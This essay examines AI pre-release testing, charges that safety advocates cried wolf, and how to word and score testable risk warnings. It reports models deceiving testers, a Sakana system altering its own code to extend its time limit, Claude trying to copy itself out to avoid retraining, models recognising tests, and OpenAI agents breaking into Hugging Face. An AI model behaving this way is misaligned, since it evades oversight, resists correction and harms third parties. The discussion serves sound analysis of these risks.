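If testing works well, the models that reach the public will mostly be safe. Suppose testers examine 20 models, get two of them repaired or withdrawn, and pass the other 18, none of which causes any harm. Someone who looks only at the released models will see only models that passed and caused no harm, and may reasonably wonder what the tests were for. The two models the testers caught will either be missing from the list of launches or appear there as safe.

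A test that finds no danger is still useful, because a company that can't tell safe models from dangerous ones has to either restrict all of them or risk releasing a dangerous one. But as with other precautions, the absence of harm after release doesn't show that the tests worked. A better measure is how often the results changed a decision. A test is a precaution only if some result could lead the company to repair, restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI's tests have met this minimum, since the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

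Tests also have to catch enough dangerous models to justify the cost of delaying safe ones. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs £100 million, that each flagged model costs £10 million in delay and repairs, and that the repairs always work. Without testing, the 20 dangerous models in the example would cost £2 billion. With the original test, the total falls to £1.14 billion: £200 million for the two that slip through and £940 million for the 94 that are flagged. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test, the total is £1.95 billion, so testing saves only £50 million. If the harms were slow to appear, the public might not notice the difference between these two results for years.

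### Who marks the tests?

The obvious objection is that companies evaluate their own models. OpenAI chose most of Astra's tests, decided what counted as a failure, used its own older models to grade some of the results, and decided what to publish. A company can judge a model too leniently because it wants to sell it, or exaggerate a danger to make the model sound powerful.

Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, and Apollo Research can offer a partial answer, because they earn nothing from sales of the models they test. AISI's work on Astra is the best argument for involving them. It revealed a problem that OpenAI's most similar test had missed, and OpenAI published the finding in its system card.

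Independence isn't much use without access, though. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. It couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to embarrass it, while those who entered the field because they fear AI may be too ready to find danger. But these biases differ from the company's, so a result that both the evaluators and the company reach is stronger evidence than either result alone.

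Outside evaluators could be especially useful when a company cancels a model, because the public will never get to try it. To check OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, an evaluator could run both that model and GPT-6 Astra on the same private tests and publish the two failure rates, without revealing how either model works.

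## Have AI safety advocates raised false alarms?

Test scores can settle an argument about one model, but many critics object to AI warnings in general. Their criticism intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

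Coxon's own argument was narrower than the headlines, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out. He did not call the companies' safety work fake. He said it was inadequate for companies racing each other, and that private companies should not be deciding by themselves whether to build such systems. That could be right even if the chance of extinction were far below 10%. But most critics went after the forecast and the people who make such forecasts. They made four separate charges:

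- People panic about every new technology, and AI is only the latest.
- Safety advocates have called one AI model after another dangerous, and each has turned out to be harmless.
- Warnings of danger help AI companies sell their products.
- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does.

Evidence that a warning served as a sales pitch or a distraction from other news doesn't show that it was false, because a true warning can serve the same purposes.

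### Does every technology cause a doomsday panic?

At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected inventions such as trains and electricity to end the world. But the early fears of both were about local harm. Some Victorian doctors thought the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires only after the wires had killed several people, so their fear was justified.

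Some people predicted that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists almost unanimously answered that it was safe. AI researchers have not reached similar agreement that AI is safe, and some of the most eminent have given warnings themselves.

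A few examples can't show how often people have feared doom from a new technology, or how often experts shared the fear. The forum user marcel2 asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of such predictions, and none knew of one. Until someone compiles one, each side can keep picking cases that support its view.

The political scientist John Mueller offers a better comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which recalls predictions of catastrophic war by people with expertise. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Even if fear of nuclear war made governments more careful, that wouldn't excuse Morgenthau's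 prediction, because he had said nothing would help. These cases are a good reason to distrust eminent people who are certain of disaster.

Failed forecasts are a weaker reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, AI alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is right that a single forecast of this kind is hard to refute, so warnings of unlikely harms need to be scored in groups. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so any list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test of forecasters, because survivors can record whether they came true.

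### Which predictions failed?

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who moderated Guo's panel, was more specific. He said safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The technology writer Daniel Jeffries made a similar accusation on Twitter.

In early 2025 a writer who fears extinction from AI examined five published accusations that AI safety advocates had raised false alarms, including those by Roose and Jeffries, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. Some critics had instead cited calls for regulation. One Forbes article treated the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development as a claim of immediate danger, though the letter gave no date for any disaster. The writer then asked Twitter users for failed predictions and received none that was both specific and clearly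 wrong.

The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and, as the writer admitted, most of the account's followers were on the same side of the debate. The standard was also strict, since vague alarms didn't count as specific predictions. Warnings without a date can't be shown to have missed one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known person predicting AI doom, has repeatedly refused to say when it will come. The audit shows that critics had little evidence that safety advocates had made many failed predictions, but it doesn't show that safety advocates forecast well.

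The writer conceded that some advocates had proposed rules for models that were too weak to justify them. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, said that models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations could threaten human existence if they were badly misaligned. It wanted developers to withdraw any they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download. The protest group StopAI reportedly demanded that companies delete every model trained with more than 10²³ operations, because any of them might suddenly become powerful enough to cause extinction. The writer could not confirm this because the group was said to have removed the claim from its website.

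Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, as the writer insisted, but anyone who proposes a threshold is also judging where the danger begins. Years of harmless use of models above the threshold count against that judgement. If the reports of what StopAI said are accurate, it raised a false alarm.

At least one famous warning that set a deadline also failed to come true. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. He added that this was "not a case of crying wolf about something I don't understand". Fortune revisited the prediction in 2022. Musk's words were vague, but he plainly meant something worse than spam or fake news, and nothing of that kind had happened by the end of 2024.

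Keenable's unsigned compilation, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, counts 44 missed predictions by 30 people since 1950, including six by Musk and three by Yudkowsky. It is useful for finding more cases, but it covers AI predictions of every kind, and a list of misses can't show how often the same people were right. Critics also sometimes mix optimistic predictions with warnings. For example, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, mentions Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. That failed promise is a good reason to doubt technology executives' forecasts in general, including their reassurances.

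Among the warnings people now argue about, most of those that gave a date are still unresolved. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes several of the warnings in this table.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: something seriously dangerous from AI | 2024 | Missed |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: an AI that matches the staff of an AI laboratory at research | End of 2027 | Open |
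| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026: about a 20% chance that misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | November 2027 | Open |
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than a 10% chance of human extinction | September 2036 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023: AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years | 2043 | Open |

Hinton and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were predicting what AI would be able to do, and such systems could arrive on time without harming anyone. The AI Futures Project is also known for changing its dates. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* made fun of the group's scenario *AI 2027* by crossing out the year and replacing it with 2028 and then 2030. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a fair record has to include both the old dates and the new ones.

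Shlegeris, who persuaded a student in 2019 not to publish a copy of GPT-2, made the forecast that can be checked soonest, after a single year. If life is normal in November 2027, someone who had found Shlegeris's 20% and a rival's 1% equally credible should still give the 20% figure a 45% chance of being the right one. He would lose some credibility, but much less than his critics will probably claim.

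The 2025 audit ended with a date for judging the safety movement, which its writer supports. If AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared by about 2035, the writer said, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

### Which warnings came true?

Safety advocates had long predicted that AI systems would deceive people or get round restrictions to finish a task. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives early examples. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude misled researchers who were testing them, and an automated scientist built by Sakana tried to change its own code to give itself more time. The supplement accepts that these systems were not dangerous, and that nobody knows whether they were really being deceptive or playing the role of a rogue AI.

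The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company's real systems. Coxon cited it on CNN when asked how AI could lead to extinction. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) considers this a feeble answer. Ball repeats the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

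Mitchell's account is a good reply to the claim that the model was beyond human control, but it doesn't refute the warning that models would do such things when people failed to stop them. Coxon complained partly that companies in a race would take too little care, and the staff who left the route open were not careful enough. The break-in therefore supports the warnings about how models behave and how companies manage them. It supports a forecast of extinction much less, because extinction would require many further steps.

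Safety advocates have also exaggerated their successes. In late 2024, researchers told Claude that they would retrain it to behave against its values, and in some runs it tried to copy itself out to avoid this. A popular activist account on Twitter announced that Claude had been caught trying to steal its own weights, the parameters that make up the model. One of the researchers objected that this made a laboratory experiment sound like a real-world escape attempt. Another reader replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. But the account had left out that the researchers set up the situation, which readers most needed to know to judge the danger.

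On this evidence, safety advocates have been better at predicting what models would do and how people would misuse them than at predicting when a disaster would follow. For example, the propaganda that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 appeared about four years late and was made with better models.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology sound powerful. The crudest version of this charge is that companies invent the danger to impress customers. Others suspect that the companies want regulation so expensive that smaller rivals can't comply.

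In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls all such stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. The first is that experts outside the big companies are equally worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign to draw attention to the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried.

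Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

His second reason is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, didn't yet work in technology in 2013, when he was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried that competing laboratories would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate. His third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

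The 2013 and 2017 conversations are the strongest of this evidence, because Amodei could hardly have been advertising a company he would not found for years. The survey is less decisive, because researchers may also enjoy believing that their field could decide the fate of humanity, and because answers vary between surveys. In an earlier one, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey still shows that the worry is common among people with no product to sell. Hinton is an awkward example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023.

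Alexander's third reason is only partly persuasive. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites strict laws and frightens some customers, but it may also attract investors who want to own the most powerful technology available.

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a version of the charge that none of the three replies rebuts. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. A customer may reason that if AI could wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some emails. Coxon could be sincere and still make Anthropic's shares more attractive. Ball also believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, so Alexander's evidence about motives doesn't rebut Ball's argument either.

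The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. He had argued much the same in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. But investors were also responding to better models and growing sales over the same years. Separating these causes would require comparing investment after prominent warnings with investment after product launches, or asking investors what persuaded them.

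Sincerity also has little to do with accuracy. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his 10%, which is a better question than whether he meant it. When a company gives the warning, outsiders can at least look at what it gave up. An executive can talk about extinction in an interview without giving up anything, but OpenAI lost an improved product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

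### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, faked political videos and AI-made sexual images of children, and thinks apocalyptic stories get in the way. *Nature* took a similar view in a 2023 editorial, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, has nearly the opposite worry, that panic will lead to rushed new laws where existing ones would mostly be enough.

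*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the criticism that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

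The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

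This is good evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is less informative about Ball's main worry, because reading five headlines once is very different from living through months of coverage. Newspaper space and parliamentary time are also limited, so an extinction debate could delay a law on fraud even if voters cared about fraud as much as before. Counting articles, hearings and bills before and after Coxon resigned could test this.

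### Alarms raised too early

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests a reason the public might ignore a true warning. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and people ridiculed him. The supplement describes a **Lemoine effect**, in which alarms about AI are "first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person". People rightly dismiss the alarm because the technology is still weak, but they also learn to regard the concern as silly, which makes it hard to raise again when the technology improves.

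The supplement applies this to machine consciousness. In science fiction, it is momentous when a machine says it has feelings. Real chatbots began saying so while they were merely imitating human writing, and companies responded by training them to treat whether they have feelings as an open question. If a later system did have feelings and said so, nobody would be surprised anymore.

The history of extinction warnings gives some support to the Lemoine effect. Techdirt's *2024* argues that the "AI panic" of 2023 led to a backlash the following year. But the concern did not stay discredited. Hubinger's post in September 2026 had more than 37 million views, which Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds odd because Hubinger and Coxon were saying nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of the same danger in a 2014 book. Twelve years of early alarms had not made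 the subject impossible to raise, so the Lemoine effect is at most a tendency.

The theory is also convenient for anyone whose warnings keep failing, since they can blame each dismissal on the public's bad habits. It is right about a narrower point, which is that we can learn little about a much stronger model from the harmlessness of a weak one. People who were right to dismiss a warning about GPT-2 therefore still had to look at the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. By the same reasoning, nobody should believe a warning about a new model just because people laughed at an earlier warning.

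### When is the preparedness paradox an excuse?

Advocates can also say that the harm did not occur because people listened. That is a fair defence if somebody took a precaution that could have prevented this particular harm and the precaution was still in place during the time the harm did not occur. The table applies this test to some warnings that critics call false alarms.

| Warning | What happened to the precaution | Could the precaution explain the absence of harm? |
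|---|---|---|
| Musk's warning of 2014 | Nobody stopped the research | No |
| Open letter of March 2023 | The pause it asked for never happened | No |
| Models above 10²³ operations | Developers released them, some with open weights | No |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI lifted it after nine months | Only during those months |
| Biological misuse of leading closed models | Safeguards remain in place | Possibly |
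| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI never released the model | Yes, if the model was dangerous |

Companies did not pause after the open letter and went on to build more powerful models, so its signatories can't credit a pause with preventing a catastrophe. The absence of one since then therefore counts fully against the idea that models slightly stronger than those of early 2023 would soon cause a catastrophe. It counts less against the letter itself, which warned of "profound risks" but did not predict a disaster within six months.

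Defenders of the letter sometimes point instead to smaller precautions, saying that it led companies and governments to test models more carefully and that this kept people safe. That could be true, but they would need to name a harm that the tests prevented, for example by citing a flaw that a developer fixed before release.

The test applies to critics as well. Someone who counts the biological warnings as false alarms while the safeguards are still running is assuming that the safeguards made no difference. The better argument that the warnings were false alarms comes from laboratory trials and from open-weight models, where the safeguards are missing.

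### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

If a wolf attack does a village a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack, provided the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to warnings because earlier ones seemed false. The best evidence on this effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

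The economists Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But casualty records don't show how people responded to warnings, so something else about those areas might be responsible.

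Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. In counties with more false alarms, fewer people had taken protective action. They estimate that the odds of acting fell by about 18% for each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of warnings that were false. Yet people seemed not to have noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated them as very rare or non-existent in their area, although over half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how false alarms that people don't remember could reduce their trust, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their own result.

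A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and compared their answers with local records. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average in their counties was about 87%. They mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% also said they would be more critical of it.

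People's stated plans for the next storm are weak evidence of how they will act. The survey also had little chance of detecting a difference, because false alarms were so common almost everywhere it covered. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. Together, the studies suggest that repeated false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to warnings, but most Americans in tornado country have not stopped responding to them.

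Forecasters who cut false alarms also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to shelter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons still thought the change was worthwhile. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when they decide how much evidence to require before warning of a risk.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the cry-wolf effect stronger. Tornadoes occur every year, so people can see why the warnings exist, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Sheltering takes a few minutes, while slowing down AI would cost billions. Tornado warnings come from one public agency, whereas AI warnings come from companies, campaigners and academics who often disagree. Trust seems to matter, since people in Trainor and colleagues' survey who trusted their local forecasters thought false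 alarms were rarer, whatever the true figure. Many people also accepted that a justified warning could turn out to be wrong, but about 35% thought of a false alarm as a warning issued without good reason.

There is very little direct evidence about AI. Jones says that people "no longer know what to believe", but also reports that 89% of the public supports regulation, which doesn't suggest that they have stopped listening. Wennerberg asked at a book event why opponents of data centres pay so little attention to extinction, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg blames this more on how researchers talk than on their record, saying that Hubinger announced a one in ten chance of extinction as cheerfully as if it were trivia, and that Shlegeris buried his warning in a long, heavily qualified post.

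Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction could still raise people's estimate of the danger in 2024, after a year of prominent warnings. But they showed each person only one set of headlines and did not vary how many failed alarms people had heard before. To measure a cry-wolf effect, researchers could remind half of the participants of Musk's missed deadline, then show everyone the same new warning, backed by the same evidence. If the reminded group took the new warning less seriously, Musk's mistake would be reducing other people's credibility.

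## How can a warning be worded so that it can be tested even if it is heeded?

Musk's 2014 warning at least gave a deadline, so people could see that he had missed it. Many warnings about AI give none, and some critics say that nobody could ever test them. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was approaching, and complained that people mostly answered that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

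Some warnings now avoid the problem Andreessen complained about. OpenAI defined its "Critical" level of hacking ability before it tested GPT-6 Astra, and Shlegeris gave both a probability and a date. But his complaint is a fair criticism of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's about Mythos Preview, which gave neither a probability nor a date.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring a newer version of the charge of unfalsifiability against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, and have been told that their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. The book argues that AIs trained by present methods will have alien motives and will kill everyone once they are strong enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems, rather than proof from a hostile superintelligence,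 and say that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its motives, because its developer trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office.

The comparison with a colleague is weak, because nobody spent months training the colleague to seem kind. But it is reasonable to ask for predictions about weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues also say the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. If it does predict that, the theory is doing badly against the evidence rather than untestable. They suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever new evidence arrives. A prediction written down beforehand would show whether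 they do.

An optimist's forecast can be as untestable as a pessimist's. Suppose two people expect exactly the same AI systems over the next ten years and disagree only about whether the last one will turn on us. No evidence from before that point can favour either forecast. To test their forecasts sooner, they have to find something earlier that they disagree about.

### The parts of a testable warning

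People often leave out the step that most needs testing. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to pick out the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, and seldom about values or present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

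Across all subjects, speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. The second figure is approximate because the AI models had to infer the unstated claims. Still, the difference suggests that audiences hear what speakers expect to happen more reliably than how they expect it to happen.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide register of predictions. Each entry would record the date, place, quantities, probability and conditions, along with who made the prediction and on what evidence. That would be enough for a weather forecast, but a warning that somebody may act on should also include what difference the precaution will make and what result would count against the person giving the warning.

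In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that abilities like those of Mythos Preview "could" make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive. The table shows how someone with the same worry about a new model might have worded the warning. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the warning | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | The developer either withholds the model from the public for six months while software makers repair flaws, or releases it at once without safeguards against hacking. |
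| Capability | In a government test, the model will build working exploits for at least half of 40 recently repaired browser flaws. |
| Harm | The national cyber agency will record at least 1,200 attacks that stop an organisation's main service for a day or more. It recorded 1,000 last year. |
| Date | Within 12 months of the announcement. |
| Probability | 20% if the developer withholds the model, 60% if it releases it. |
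| Effect of the precaution | Withholding the model lowers the chance by 40 percentage points, because software makers will repair most of the flaws it finds before attackers get a similar model. |
| What would count against the warning | The model fails the exploit test; most of the flaws are still there after six months; or the developer releases the model and attacks stay below 1,200. |

The threshold of 1,200 is high enough that chance alone would rarely produce it, and neither the developer nor its critics do the counting. The condition needs to be defined with the same care, because if the developer lets 10,000 companies use the model after four months, people could disagree about whether it has withheld the model or released it. Whoever writes the warning should name somebody to decide, and state that the forecast lapses if neither description fits.

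The line about repairs matters because it can prove false even when everything else in the warning holds. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported in open-source projects. Someone who had written this line about Mythos Preview would have been wrong about how the precaution worked, however many attacks occurred.

### Scoring a warning after somebody heeds it

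Suppose the developer withholds the model and the agency records 1,050 attacks. That outcome can count for or against the 20% forecast, which was about what would happen if the model was withheld. The 60% forecast was about what would happen if the model was released, and nobody will ever know how many attacks would have followed a release.

The table gives Brier scores for the warner, a critic who expected no trouble either way, and an alarmist who exaggerated the danger of a release. For a single forecast, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

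| | Forecast if withheld | Forecast if released | Score after 1,050 attacks | Score if attacks had passed 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 20% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Critic | 5% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Alarmist | 20% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The critic's forecast scored slightly better than the warner's. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now be about 54% confident in the critic's figure for this branch. The score doesn't measure who was right about what a release would do, where they disagreed far more.

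It also doesn't address the alarmist's 99% forecast. A forecaster who is sure that the developer will withhold the model can predict anything about a release without being penalized. Publishing the forecasts before the developer decides helps a little. If the true chance of harm after a release is 60%, saying 99% worsens the expected score for a release by 0.152 (the square of 0.39). But if there is only a one in ten chance that the developer releases the model anyway, the average penalty is 0.015. The exaggeration may also frighten the developer into withholding the model, making the penalty even less likely.

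Scorers therefore need other evidence about what would have happened if the warning had been ignored. Capability claims can provide some of it, since testers can run the exploit test even if the model is never released to the public. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an example from biology, a survey of 77 forecasters that accompanied the 2025 laboratory trial. The median virologist had predicted that 40% of beginners would succeed with AI, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate forecasting record) had predicted 16%, both of which were far too high.

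Parry and colleagues had also asked for estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The group also gave a median estimate of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This ties a harm that may never happen to an experiment that researchers can run next year, even with safeguards on public models.

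Places and models without the precaution can also provide evidence. The warner could add in advance: "If anyone can download a model that passes the same exploit test, there is a 50% chance that attacks will pass 1,200 in the following year." The figure is lower than 60% because defenders will have had time to make repairs. GLM-5.3 provided roughly this kind of test in 2026, and a written forecast would have specified in advance how many attacks counted as a rise.

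When a warning can't be tested directly, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest using interim signs and comparison with other forecasters, as long as everyone labels the result provisional. Signs such as the share of flaws repaired seem useful. Agreement among forecasters is much weaker evidence, because they may all share a mistaken assumption.

### Why a conditional forecast may not show what a precaution does

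The warner's table puts the chance of harm at 20% if the developer withholds the model and 60% if the developer releases it. The warner then concludes that withholding the model lowers the chance of harm by 40 percentage points. This conclusion is valid only if the developer's decision is unrelated to how dangerous the model was. The two are usually related, since developers tend to restrict the models that worry them most.

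Suppose that of 100 new models, 50 are dangerous and 50 are mild. A dangerous model has a 40% chance of leading to a major attack if its developer releases it freely and a 20% chance if the developer restricts it. For a mild model, the chances are 4% and 2%, so restriction halves the risk for both kinds. Suppose also that the developers are good judges, and restrict 45 of the dangerous models and only 5 of the mild ones.

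| | Dangerous models | Mild models | Expected major attacks | Chance per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 45 | 5 | 9.1 | 18.2% |
| Released freely | 5 | 45 | 3.8 | 7.6% |

A forecaster who knows all this, but not which kind a particular model is, should give an 18% chance of harm if its developer restricts it and 8% if not. Both forecasts are accurate, but together they make restriction seem to more than double the danger. In fact, the average chance would have been 11% if developers had restricted all 100 models and 22% if they had released them all freely.

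The bias can also make a precaution look more effective than it is. A careful company may be more likely both to restrict its models and to train them well, in which case its good record is partly due to the training. Warners can avoid both problems by writing "if a coin flip decided whether the developer withheld this model" instead of "if the developer withholds this model." The coin flip gives listeners no reason to wonder why the developer withheld the model, so the warning is only about the effect of withholding it.

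### Conditional markets and random decisions

Economists have argued for years about this problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all the trades if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use such markets to adopt whichever policies traders expect to lead to better results.

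Critics object that the prices are conditional forecasts and may not show a policy's effect. In the example above, a contract paying £1 after a major attack would trade at about 18p on condition that the developer restricts the model and 8p on condition that it doesn't. A government that mistook this difference for the effect of restrictions would forbid them and make everyone less safe.

Hanson answers that the trouble comes from decision-makers knowing things that traders don't. If everyone can see that a particular model is dangerous, its contracts will correctly trade at 20p with the restriction and 40p without it. This is a reasonable defence of markets on public policy, but it works less well for AI companies, which keep much of their evidence private. A company could fix part of the problem by publishing its test results while trading is still open.

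Another remedy is for an organisation to announce that it will decide one case in 20 by coin flip, and that only bets on those cases will count. Because the flip doesn't depend on the danger, the prices should settle near the true averages of 11p and 22p. But 19 bets in 20 would be void, which gives traders little reason to do much research. The coin flip would also sometimes lead to the release of a dangerous model that its developer would otherwise have restricted.

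Nobody should randomize the response to a warning that a model might help to start a pandemic, but randomizing is a better idea for frequent, minor harms. A developer that isn't sure whether a stricter fraud filter is worth the annoyance could apply it to a random half of its accounts for a month. Comparing the number of frauds in each half would show what the filter did, without any market.

### Attempts to forecast both branches

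Researchers have tried to estimate AI dangers with and without precautions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, depended heavily on what the experts were asked to assume.

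| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

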